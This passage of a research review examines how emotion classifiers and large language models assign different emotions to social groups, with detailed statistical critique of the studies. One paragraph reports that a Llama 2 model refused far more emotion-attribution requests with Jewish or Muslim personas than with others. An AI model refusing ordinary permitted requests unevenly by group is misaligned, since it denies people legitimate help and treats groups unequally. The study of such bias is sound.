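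The Equity Evaluation Corpus has the same weakness, and Kadan and colleagues made it worse by leaving out the 240 sentences without an emotion word. Kiritchenko and Mohammad reported that, in the 2018 competition, changing the gender tended to shift scores slightly more in those sentences than in the corpus as a whole. When the woman's sentence scored higher for valence, the average gap was 0.025 in the sentences without an emotion word and 0.020 in the whole corpus.

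Emotion words are useful because readers can agree that "Roger feels fearful" expresses fear, and that the text gives no reason to score Jerome differently. The word also doesn't fully determine the answer for a system that predicts intensity, which still has to estimate how much fear the sentence expresses. The objection therefore applies mainly to comparisons of labels, where a demographic parity ratio close to 1 on these templates may show only that the classifier recognizes the emotion words.

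Templates make the correct label clear but the task too easy. CrowS-Pairs has harder sentences, but it doesn't provide correct labels for them. The captions that Herbert and colleagues used in 2025 partly solve this problem because they came with emotion labels.

### Faulty pairs in CrowS-Pairs

Blodgett and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs against a long list of faults. They estimate that only 3% of pairs have none of these faults, or 7% if spelling and grammar errors and other basic inconsistencies are ignored.

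In one pair, the two groups are a Scottish horse and an American horse. Another pair changes "poor" to "rich" in "Vince was poor so he had very little money", which makes no sense. Many pairs compare groups of different kinds. "Poor" becomes "white" 18 times, and "Jew" becomes "white" 12 times.

Nangia and colleagues had earlier checked 100 pairs themselves, with a very different result: most annotators accepted 80% as valid. They used a different standard, asking annotators to look for a recognizable stereotype and a minimal change between the sentences, while Blodgett and colleagues also asked whether the comparison was logical, natural and meaningful. Nangia and colleagues have since accepted the criticism, and they warn on their project page that CrowS-Pairs "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models.

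Some faults in the sentence pairs don't matter for a test of emotion. For example, Blodgett and colleagues reject pairs whose stereotype is harmless, but a harmless sentence can still show that a classifier reacts to the group term. Kadan and colleagues also removed many differences in words other than the group term when they edited the pairs, and they left out the pairs about wealth and disability.

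Two problems remain after this kind of editing. First, naming the dominant group can produce odd English, such as "little white Drew", and the oddness may affect a classifier's predictions. Second, some sentences warrant different emotions for different groups. In an example from Nangia and colleagues, a rider called either DeShawn or Hunter clutches the reins after seeing members of the Ku Klux Klan. A Black rider has more reason to be afraid, so a higher fear score for DeShawn could be accurate, but a matched-pair test would count it as bias.

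Blodgett and colleagues concede that crowd-writing yields a wider range of sentences than researchers would think of, and stereotypes that matter to the people who write them. They suggest involving experts and people who have experienced such harm. More recent work focuses on context. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) praises the minimal pairs but criticizes how short and isolated the sentences are, and Govil, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *COBIAS*, propose a way to measure whether such tests supply enough context to be reliable. Researchers still use CrowS-Pairs. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to current models but cautions that a good result does not show that a model is unbiased.

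### Bias inside a model and bias in its use

In its original form, CrowS-Pairs tests a language model before it is trained for a task. A 2020 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues casts doubt on whether such tests can predict bias in the finished system. The researchers made word embeddings more or less biased, then used each version in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and systems that detect hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, bias in the embeddings did not reliably predict bias in the systems, and in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

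One reply is that the two measurements concerned different biases. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation disappeared when the internal test and the test of the finished system used different sentences.

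None of these studies tested emotion detection. Hate speech detection is the closer of the two tasks because it also labels a whole text, and the internal measure failed there even after the correction. A language model's original CrowS-Pairs score is therefore a poor guide to the affective bias of a classifier built from it. This objection does not apply to Kadan and colleagues, who ran the sentences through finished emotion classifiers, but such classifiers may still behave differently on real messages than on test sentences.

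### Where the label differences of 2023 came from

All 26 demographic parity ratios below 0.80 in the 2023 study came from CrowS-Pairs, the collection whose quality is most disputed. Kadan and colleagues attribute this to its realistic sentences. Another explanation is that most of these sentences contain no emotion word, so a classifier that must choose one of four emotions has little evidence to use, and almost any rewording might change the label. Comparing swaps between two white names with swaps between a white name and a Black name would help to separate these explanations. If both kinds of swap changed the labels equally often, the changes would not be evidence of racial bias.

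Some of the 26 results are more credible than others, because random changes would tend to cancel out in a ratio based on many sentences. The more credible ones are three from the BERT classifier's predictions on the 566 pairs about race and two from another classifier's predictions on the 263 pairs about gender. The templates also test race and gender and did not confirm these five results, but they are poor at revealing differences in labels. The other 21 ratios concern religion and are based on 104 sentences per group, often with only a few labels for a given emotion, and neither of the other collections mentions religion.

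## What have tests of trained sentiment and emotion classifiers found?

Most tested classifiers score otherwise identical sentences differently depending on which social group the sentences mention. The differences are usually small, and their direction varies with the emotion, the model and the test sentences. A few differences recur across many models, though the studies do not always emphasize these.

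### The competition systems of 2018

Kiritchenko and Mohammad examined 219 submissions from 50 teams. Each submission predicted valence or the intensity of one emotion. After Bonferroni correction, 75% to 86% of the submissions, depending on the task, consistently gave higher scores to one gender. Across all tasks, more submissions gave higher scores to one race (186, or 85%) than to one gender (167, or 76%). The table shows how many submissions gave significantly higher scores to each group.

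| Predicted quality | Submissions | Women higher | Men higher | African American names higher | European American names higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

Most submissions gave African American names higher scores for the three negative emotions and lower scores for joy and valence.

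The results for gender are harder to interpret because there are so many gender stereotypes that almost any result would match one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad find the results consistent with the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. But the opposite results for anger and fear would also have matched common stereotypes, those of angry men and fearful women.

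The submissions were also not independent of one another. Many teams entered several tasks, all teams in a given task received the same training tweets, and many used the same lists of emotion words. The 28 submissions that linked anger to African American names are therefore weaker evidence than 28 independent findings would be.

Among submissions with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, although the scores for one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) equate a gap of 3% of the range with taking one star from 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority group, or changing three of every 100 from the best rating to the worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that they changed only one word per sentence, whereas a longer text may contain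 several gendered words.

More submissions had a statistically significant racial gap than a significant gender gap, even though the racial gaps were smaller. This may be partly because the test averages over names, which lets it detect very small differences.

The most accurate systems were usually biased too. Of the five most accurate submissions for each task, four had a significant racial difference for anger and four for fear, and all five did for joy, sadness and valence. Most of the submissions without a significant racial difference did badly in the competition.

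Kiritchenko and Mohammad also repeated the gender test on sentences without an emotion word, such as "I saw my sister in the market". Only 29 of the 219 submissions showed a significant difference, but this test had 44 comparisons per submission instead of 1,584. The differences mostly ran in the same direction as before. Women got the higher score in all 13 significant differences for joy and valence, and men did in six of the eight for fear.

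### Four pre-trained models in 2023

The 2018 systems mostly predated BERT. Kadan and colleagues later fine-tuned four newer models on the same tweets and tested them: BERT, GPT-2, XLNet (a later alternative to BERT) and T5 (a Google model that treats every language task as turning one text into another). Each has roughly 350 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, which is very few by 2026 standards.

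The next table gives a selection of their demographic parity ratios, where 1 means parity and anything below 0.80 counts as biased.

| Groups | Label | Test sentences | BERT | GPT-2 | XLNet | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Anger | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 0.964 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Men and women | Anger | CrowS-Pairs | 0.836 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| White and Black | Fear | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 0.961 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
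| White and Black | Fear | CrowS-Pairs | 0.743 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.867 |
| White and Black | Joy | CrowS-Pairs | 0.797 | 0.936 | 0.804 | 0.971 |
| Christian and Muslim | Joy | CrowS-Pairs | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.856 | 0.624 |
| Christian and Muslim | Sadness | CrowS-Pairs | 0.666 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.500 |

By this measure, only T5 is biased by gender and only BERT by race, but all four models are biased by religion. The lowest ratio in the study, 0.375, is T5's ratio for joy between Christian and Jewish sentences. Kadan and colleagues conclude that affective bias is greatest for religion.

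However, the religious ratios come from only 104 sentences per group, and the counts behind them can be worked out, as with GPT-2 earlier. The counts below, together with matching counts for anger and for the Jewish sentences, reproduce every published religious ratio to within 0.002.

| Model | Fear: Christian | Fear: Muslim | Joy: Christian | Joy: Muslim | Sadness: Christian | Sadness: Muslim |
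|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54 | 63 | 11 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-2 | 68 | 77 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| XLNet | 34 | 42 | 7 | 6 | 30 | 16 |
| T5 | 47 | 60 | 8 | 5 | 18 | 9 |

Joy has the most extreme ratios of the religious findings, but it is the least reliable because the counts are small and the direction of the difference varies between models. The ratio of 0.455 in BERT comes from 5 sentences against 11, and in GPT-2 the difference is reversed, with more joy for Muslims. The most extreme ratio, 0.375 in T5, comes from 3 sentences for Jews against 8 for Christians.

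All four models gave the fear label to 8 to 13 more Muslim than Christian sentences. They also gave it to more Muslim than Jewish sentences, though the difference in BERT was only two. Because fear was a common label, only T5's ratio for fear between Christians and Muslims (0.783) falls below the threshold. All four models also labelled fewer Muslim sentences as sad. This agreement is the study's best evidence of religious bias, but the four results are not independent, since the models had the same fine-tuning data and the same 104 sentences.

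### How many differences survive correction

Kadan and colleagues also ran 44 paired t-tests for each model, one for each emotion in each comparison, without correcting for the number of tests. The counts below come from a recount of their tables.

| Model | Tests | p below 0.05 | Expected by chance | p below 0.05/176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 44 | 22 | About 2 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 44 | 16 | About 2 | 6 |
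| XLNet | 44 | 18 | About 2 | 2 |
| T5 | 44 | 21 | About 2 | 6 |
| All | 176 | 77 | About 9 | 20 |

Chance would produce about nine significant results in 176 tests, so it cannot plausibly explain 77. The general finding that these classifiers react to group terms is therefore safe, but the individual results are less certain. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction to all 176 tests, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.0003 and leaves only 20 significant results. Correcting for the 44 BERT tests alone would keep at most two more BERT results. Bonferroni is strict because it tries to avoid even one false result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which accepts that about 5% of the reported findings may be false, would keep about 40.

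Counting only the 20 results that remain significant changes which groups appear most affected. Nine concern race, seven concern gender and four concern religion, although race and religion had the same number of tests. Small samples are one reason, since 104 pairs can establish only a large difference. The result for joy between Christians and Muslims in BERT, which had the ratio of 0.455, has a p-value of 0.033 and does not remain significant.

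None of the surviving results concerns non-binary people. Kadan and colleagues report that the models strongly associate this group with fear, and they link this to homophobia. T5 gave sentences about non-binary people higher fear scores than sentences about men or women, but BERT gave them lower scores.

Even the surviving p-values are probably too small, since ten of them come from the near-identical sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

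### Where the models disagree

The title of the 2023 preprint, *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy*, makes two claims that the tables can test. The first holds for two of the four models:

- GPT-2 gave higher anger scores to sentences about Black people in all three collections, but only the result from the Equity Evaluation Corpus survives correction.
- T5 did so in the Equity Evaluation Corpus and CrowS-Pairs, and only the CrowS-Pairs result survives.
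- XLNet gave higher anger scores to the white names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus (p = 0.041) and showed no significant difference elsewhere.
- BERT showed no significant difference in any collection.

The evidence for the claim about joy is stronger. On CrowS-Pairs, all four models gave higher joy scores to sentences about white people, with p-values below 0.05, although only GPT-2's result remained significant after correction. The differences on the templates were slight.

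The strongest racial result in the 2023 study, which its title doesn't mention, is that BERT and T5 both gave higher fear scores to sentences about white people. This occurred in both the Equity Evaluation Corpus and CrowS-Pairs, and all four results held up. In 2018, most submitted systems had linked fear to African American names on almost the same template sentences. The two findings may be compatible because the 2018 systems scored fear separately, while the 2023 classifiers divided probability among four emotions. If a Black name raises the probability of anger or sadness in these classifiers, it must lower the probability of another emotion, possibly fear. Without the other three probabilities for each sentence, we can't tell whether the newer models associate white people with fear or only associate Black people with other emotions.

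On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, GPT-2 and XLNet gave women higher anger scores, but T5 gave men higher ones, and all three differences remained statistically significant after correction. All four models gave men higher sadness scores, contrary to the stereotype that women are sad, and three of those differences remained significant after correction. The average gaps were tiny, between 0.009 and 0.027, and the 2018 submissions had split almost evenly on which gender they scored higher.

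Some of these disagreements may come from chance in training rather than from the models themselves. Fine-tuning begins from partly random settings, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias varied substantially between training runs that differed only in those settings, even when accuracy stayed the same. They therefore trained every classifier five times and took a majority vote. Kadan and colleagues report only one classifier per model, so a second GPT-2 classifier might have had different biases.

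### Results in other languages

Two studies from 2023 tested sentiment classifiers in English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Both trained the classifiers on Amazon reviews to predict a rating from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then compared the predicted ratings for matched pairs.

*Bias Beyond English*, which introduced the four-language corpus, found that classifiers in the other languages tended to be more biased than English ones with the same design and amount of training data. The comparison is imperfect because the English test indicates race by first names, while the German and Japanese tests name the minority explicitly, which is a stronger signal. The English classifiers were also the most accurate. The type of signal and the amount of data do not explain the higher gender bias in the other languages, but differences in accuracy might.

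The same study compared BERT-type models with a simpler classifier based only on which words a review contains. The simpler classifier was more biased in every language, and its errors were more extreme. In German, replacing a majority term with a minority one often changed its rating from very positive to very negative. The BERT-type model's ratings changed more moderately, such as from neutral to negative, and some moved in the opposite direction, so the changes partly cancelled out. An average alone would not distinguish many small errors from a few drastic ones.

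Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez used the same sentences to examine a common shortcut for languages with few labelled reviews. Developers take a model pre-trained on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews and apply it directly to another language, such as Japanese. These classifiers were usually more biased than those trained in a single language, sometimes dramatically. In Japanese, the single-language classifier had almost no gender bias, but the one transferred from English rated sentences about men clearly lower. In German, racial bias rose sharply when the multilingual model replaced the German one, even with German reviews for fine-tuning, so the English reviews were not the main cause there.

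The average racial difference never favoured the minority in any of the four languages with a racial test, whatever the type of model. Gender bias, by contrast, varied in direction across the languages and often went against men. *Bias Beyond English* suggests that sentiment classifiers may rate men more negatively because text associates them with violence and aggression as well as competence. The racial result agrees with the 2018 valence scores and is better supported than any claim about a single emotion such as anger.

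### Newer classifiers

Few researchers have repeated these tests on recent models. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) gave the whole Equity Evaluation Corpus to four language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They asked each model, without fine-tuning it, for an intensity from 1 to 100. They rank Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, as the least biased, but the ranking combines six test sets, most of them unrelated to emotion. They compare the groups' average emotion scores without the significance test used in 2018, so a small gap could be noise. Herbert and colleagues, who swapped the gender in captions, tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 among other models and report that large language models reproduce gender biases found in people.

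The largest recent test, by Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), examines bias related to who wrote a text, not whom it mentions. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* uses 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share their feelings and tag each post with a mood. The study judged the classifiers against the writers' own tags rather than other readers' opinions. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and set stricter cutoffs where it ran more tests, which avoids the main statistical weakness of the 2023 study.

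The researchers counted how often a classifier called a negative post positive or a positive post negative. Men's posts had significantly higher error rates than women's in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment, 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, and 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag. Women's posts never had a significantly higher rate. The large language models, which the researchers added after registering their plan, showed the same pattern. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not send posts to outside services, so the result may not extend to the largest commercial models.

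Whether this is affective bias depends on its cause. Smirnov and colleagues also analysed 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, with the emotion word removed. Human readers chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of judgments of men's descriptions and 23.6% of judgments of women's. Men may give fewer clues to what they feel, in which case part of the gap comes from the text itself, and even an ideal classifier would make more mistakes with men. Or readers may overlook the clues men give, and classifiers trained on their labels would learn to overlook them too. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

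Either way, the gap can distort comparisons between groups. If e is the error rate for women and e + Δ is the rate for men, a group of women will appear to express an emotion more often than a group of men who express it equally often, by

apparent excess = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

With error rates of 20% for women and 30% for men, the excess is 0.8 / 0.7 − 1, or 14%. Smirnov and colleagues found an excess above 10% for 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and as high as 50% for some. These figures compare an all-female group with an all-male one, so the distortion would be smaller in mixed groups. For comparison, the researchers cite a 40% rise in sadness on American social media after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

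## Do large language models attribute different emotions to different groups?

In a task called emotion attribution, researchers describe an event to a large language model, say who experiences it and ask what that person's main emotion would be. The answer clearly concerns that person's feelings, whereas a classifier's label "fear" doesn't specify who is afraid.

Most of these studies use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a member of a group. In one case, a version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, was given the event "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". It answered anger as a man and sadness as a woman. When asked to explain, it attributed the man's anger to a "natural instinct" to defend oneself and the woman's sadness to a sense of loss and distance.

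### Angry men and sad women

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) draws on 7,586 events from an international survey published in 1994, in which about 3,000 people described situations where they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. Five models (GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) responded to every event as a man and as a woman, under three wordings of the persona instruction, and could name any emotion. This produced 227,580 answers, of which 212,936 remained after the researchers removed those longer than one word.

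| Answer | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

Both personas received the same events, as in a matched-pair design. The anger counts give a demographic parity ratio of about 0.53, far lower than the 2023 classifiers' ratios for anger and gender on template sentences, which were above 0.95. However, those sentences named the emotion, whereas it mostly has to be inferred from these events.

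For 53% of the events where the models answered "anger" as a man, they also answered "anger" as a woman. For the rest, their answer as a woman was often sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues see this as a shift away from agency, because an angry person wants to do something about a wrong, while a sad person feels helpless.

The models differed widely, which the combined counts don't show. The largest Llama 2 model gave "anger" 3,270 times when answering as a man and only 645 times when answering as a woman. Mistral showed the smallest gender differences, followed by GPT-4, which still gave "hurt" twice as often when answering as a woman and "pride" twice as often when answering as a man. Three of the five models were versions of Llama 2, which showed the largest differences, so the totals exaggerate the gap for the other two. All five models are now several generations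 old.

### Stereotype or experience?

Men and women might feel differently about the same events, in which case the models' answers could be accurate. To check, the researchers had the middle-sized Llama 2 model choose from the survey's seven emotions and compared its choices with what the respondents had reported, using two standard measures, recall and precision. For anger, recall is the share of events reported as anger for which the model also answered anger, and precision is the share of the model's anger answers that matched the respondents' reports.

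Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model predicted an emotion relative to how often that emotion was the true answer. The last column below gives this as the number of predictions per 100 events with that emotion.

| Emotion | Persona | Recall | Precision | Answers per 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Man | 0.93 | 0.51 | 182 |
| Anger | Woman | 0.49 | 0.81 | 60 |
| Sadness | Man | 0.88 | 0.85 | 104 |
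| Sadness | Woman | 0.98 | 0.46 | 213 |

With a male persona, the model identified nearly all the anger that respondents had reported, but it also predicted anger in almost as many cases where they had not reported it. With a female persona, it missed half the anger and predicted sadness more than twice as often as respondents had reported it. The errors were concentrated on the stereotypical emotion for each gender, which would not be expected if the personas had helped the model reflect real experience. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues therefore conclude that the answers follow stereotypes. The argument with a dear person illustrates their point, because the woman who described it had reported anger.

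The survey is an imperfect standard for judging a model's answers. Its organizers asked people for examples of each emotion, so it contains about 1,095 events per emotion and cannot show whether men get angry more often than women. It also records only one emotion per event, but an argument can leave a person both angry and sad, so some of the "wrong" answers are reasonable. However, mixed feelings do not explain why the errors ran in opposite directions for the two personas. A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared only one model's answers with the survey, on the grounds that all five models showed the same patterns.

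If models had learned how groups really differ, telling them about the respondent should make their answers more accurate. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested this with the same survey and five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models received every combination of seven facts about the respondent, including gender, age, religion and country. Every combination reduced accuracy for Gemma 3 and a small DeepSeek model. Age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8. Llama 3.2 improved only with certain sets of four or five facts, from 56.0% to at most 57.2%. Seven facts allow 127 combinations, so a gain of that size in the best of them could easily be due to chance.

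The models' associations do have some basis in how people write, though. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o guessed whether a man or a woman had written a review. When the prompt drew attention to emotion, the model guessed "woman" for 86% of women's reviews and 62% of men's. Among guesses that it justified by emotion or style, the figures were 81% and 42%. Men and women may express emotion differently without feeling differently, and a model trained on text learns only from the expression. Even a real difference would not settle whether people should be treated differently.

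### Nationality and religion

*From Anger to Joy* used the same survey with 110 nationalities, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. It tested GPT-4o mini and small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. When asked about a big fight with one's parents, Gemma 2 answered "anger" in the persona of an American and "sadness" in the persona of a Zambian.

Across the four models, shame was attributed more often to Asian and Pacific nationalities, and fear, joy and disappointment to African ones. Embarrassment and regret were attributed more often to Western Europeans, and frustration and disgust to Eastern Europeans. Some explanations were openly stereotypical. For example, Llama 3.2, responding as an Indian to a question about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, replied that such discussions were common because of family expectations.

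The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of real respondents from 16 countries. Accuracy was between 85% and 98% for joy, but it ranged from 33% in Sweden to 66% in Malawi for anger, and from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi for shame. Although the models linked shame with Asia, they correctly identified only 34% of the events in which Chinese respondents had felt it.

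When the prompt also stated the person's gender, accuracy rose for men's anger and for women's fear and sadness. Part of this would happen with any model that answers "anger" more often for men, because it would also identify more of the real cases. The published figures are also strangely regular, with accuracy rising by exactly 0.05 for women's fear in all 16 countries and for men's anger in 15 of them. Separate measurements would normally vary much more, so these particular results need checking before anyone relies on them.

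Emotional differences between personas are harder to interpret for religion than for gender. Religions teach their followers to cultivate certain feelings, so a difference between a Buddhist and a Catholic persona may reflect doctrine. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 19 personas: a non-religious person, and devout, practising and merely cultural members of six religious groups. They worded each persona in three ways and collected just over three million answers.

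All the models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, which fits Buddhist teaching. Other results look more like caricature. The smaller Llama 3 model's most common answer for Jews was "kvetch", a word of Yiddish origin for complaining. The Llama 2 models strongly tended to attribute shame to Jews, and often attributed fear, shame and gratitude to Muslims. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often gave *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, but the Llama 3 models more often gave *krodha*, meaning wrath. This reversal within one model family is hard to reconcile with a stable picture of Hindu teaching. GPT-4o used almost no religious vocabulary and, except for Buddhists, showed only small differences between religions.

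Some models refused to answer some requests. One Llama 2 model refused 55.6% of requests with a Jewish persona and 31.8% with a Muslim one, but only 8.5% with a Protestant one and almost none with a non-religious one. Refusal rates were under 8% in the smaller Llama 3 model and nearly zero in the larger one, and GPT-4o never refused. Refusing more often for some groups is itself unequal treatment. Refusals also distort comparisons of the remaining answers, because the events a model refuses to discuss are unlikely to be a random selection.

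### Race in words and in faces

In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) extended the method to race and images. They tested four open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that accept both text and images. They used 2,100 events from the same survey and 400 photographs of people with neutral expressions, 50 for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black, Latin and White). For each event, they indicated race in the prompt with a written label such as "a White Male", a photograph, or both.

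With written labels, the models attributed anger to Black people about 34,300 times and to Asian people 24,600 times. They attributed shame most often to Asian people. They attributed guilt to White people about 20,000 times and to Latin people 13,800 times. Men were assigned anger and frustration more often than women, and women were assigned fear more often than men. Women were also assigned sadness more often, except among Black people.

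Photographs produced the same association between Black people and anger, but the differences between races were smaller. Of 48 comparisons between races, 47 were statistically significant with labels alone, 44 with both labels and photographs, and 38 with photographs alone.

These counts of significant results are weak evidence, because the researchers repeated each label 50 times per event to match the number of photographs. Repeating a prompt mostly produces the same answer, so the p-values for labels are far too small. The size of the gaps is more informative. In Gemma 3, the gap between races for a single emotion was often more than 10,000 answers with labels, but rarely more than 5,000 with photographs.

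One possible reason is that the models could not tell a person's race from a photograph. When the researchers asked them to, they agreed with the person's own description 77% of the time on average, and Gemma 3 did so 80% of the time. Suppose that Gemma 3 reacted to its own guess as strongly as to a written label, and that its wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other three races. The gap would then shrink to

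0.80 − 0.20 / 3 = 0.73

of its size with labels. A gap of 10,000 would fall to about 7,300, which is still well above what the photographs produced. Misread faces therefore explain only part of the drop. The rest suggests that these models can identify race but make less use of it when nobody has put it into words.

Among photographs of Black people, those showing the darkest of three skin tones received the most attributions of anger, for both men and women. But there were only 16 photographs for each combination of tone and gender, so a few faces that happened to look stern could have produced this result. The statistical tests treated every answer as a separate observation, although thousands of answers about one photograph provide little evidence about other people with the same skin tone.

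Refusals also complicate this comparison. The models refused about a million of 30 million requests, more than twice as often with photographs as with labels, and most often for Black people.

### A test of models from 2026

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, October 2026) tested four recent models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. All are small or cheap to run compared with their makers' best models. Each model read 300 false and 300 true news headlines under 12 personas that combined race (White, Black or Asian), gender and age, and described its reaction to them on six scales, such as calm, neutral or angry.

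A model may favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question six times, once for each possible order of the options. They kept an answer only if at least four of the six agreed. The earlier persona studies lacked this safeguard.

The models assigned more negative reactions to Black personas than to White ones in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons. There were 96 possible comparisons, across four models, six scales and four types of headline (true or false, with or without a note saying which). The pattern also appeared for headlines unrelated to race. The models also mostly assigned more negative reactions to Asian and female personas, while the effect of age varied.

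The note about whether a headline was true had a large effect even without a persona. Claude Haiku 4.5 called itself confident in 22% of its reactions to false headlines without the note, and in 99.6% with it. The racial differences between personas remained, so a model can become much more positive overall and still treat personas unequally.

This direction is more consistent than any found in the older tests of anger or fear in classifiers, and it matches those tests' results for valence, where African American names usually scored lower. The agreement in 82 of 84 comparisons is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparisons share the same headlines and personas. The count also shows only which group did worse, not by how much.

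### Does a persona prompt reveal a bias or request one?

Critics can object that a persona prompt asks for a stereotype. In one of the instructions used in their two studies, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues told the model that it was "critical" to stay true to the "characteristics and attributes of this role". If the role is "a woman", the model can only draw on what it has learned about women in general. Its answer may show that it has learned the stereotype without showing that it would apply it to a real woman who described an argument.

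The way a prompt conveys the group may matter too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that an explicit description such as "a Hispanic woman" may trigger stereotypes more readily than a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", plausibly because explicit descriptions are more closely tied to generalizations about groups in the training text. Real users often reveal their group less directly, so *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six kinds of cue that differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use, including names and histories of real conversations.

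Role-play cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2025 study of race, the prompts with written labels had the models say what "a Black female" or "a White Male" would feel, without pretending to be anyone, and the differences were still large. But like persona prompts, these gave the model no information about the person except their group, which encourages it to generalize.

Herbert and colleagues' captions are a better test of what happens when gender is only one detail among several. Each of the 1,000 captions described a person, what they were doing and where. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, chose from 26 emotions for a male and a female version of each caption. The researchers conclude that most models were biased for at least one emotion, but their table shows this for only three of the six. Four of the 155 tests had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the eight or so expected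 by chance. GPT-5 mini showed no significant difference for any emotion, and its counts for anger and sadness were almost identical for men and women.

The tests behind this null result compared total counts, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring the pairing of the captions also made a small but consistent difference harder to detect. However, the tests are unlikely to have missed a gap as large as the one in 2024, when anger was almost twice as common for men.

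An even less direct test also found little difference between groups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, asked eight models to think of a group, describe an everyday object such as a table, and then say whether the description was more of a comedy or a tragedy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose comedy for 77.7% of descriptions after thinking of an advantaged group and 78.0% after a disadvantaged one. The researchers count the first figure as a sign of favouritism, but the model chose comedy about equally often for both kinds of group.

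Only GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 showed gaps of more than about two percentage points, with comedy 8 and 5 points more common for advantaged groups, respectively. The averages may hide differences between particular groups, since several models' descriptions were more often tragic after prompts about disability, excess weight or mental illness. The study also classes women as advantaged and men as disadvantaged, which makes its totals hard to interpret. The published figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are identical to three decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

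Mentioning a group without a persona can still produce a very large difference, as Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, discovered. They told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, that they were interviewers who had just decided to hire a candidate. The only fact about the candidate was their sex. Each model then filled in a personality questionnaire about the person, which includes a scale for emotionality, made up of fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The researchers measured the gap as

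d = (mean for women − mean for men) / average standard deviation

In English, the gender gap (d) in questionnaire responses was 1.76 for GPT-5.2, 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.98 when American men and women describe themselves. In Korean, the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 2.04, compared with 0.41 for people in South Korea. Three models developed mainly for East Asian languages had gaps below 0.2 in English, so a large gap is not inevitable.

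The comparison with people probably exaggerates the models' bias. The standard deviation for people reflects how much individuals differ, while for a model it reflects how much 400 answers to the same prompt differ, which may be very little. If women score 0.3 points higher on average, d is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, but 2 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A model can get a high d by describing all women in nearly the same way. This would also be stereotyping, but of a different kind from rating women as far more emotional than men. Choi and colleagues warn that self-descriptions and a model's predictions about a stranger do not measure the same thing.

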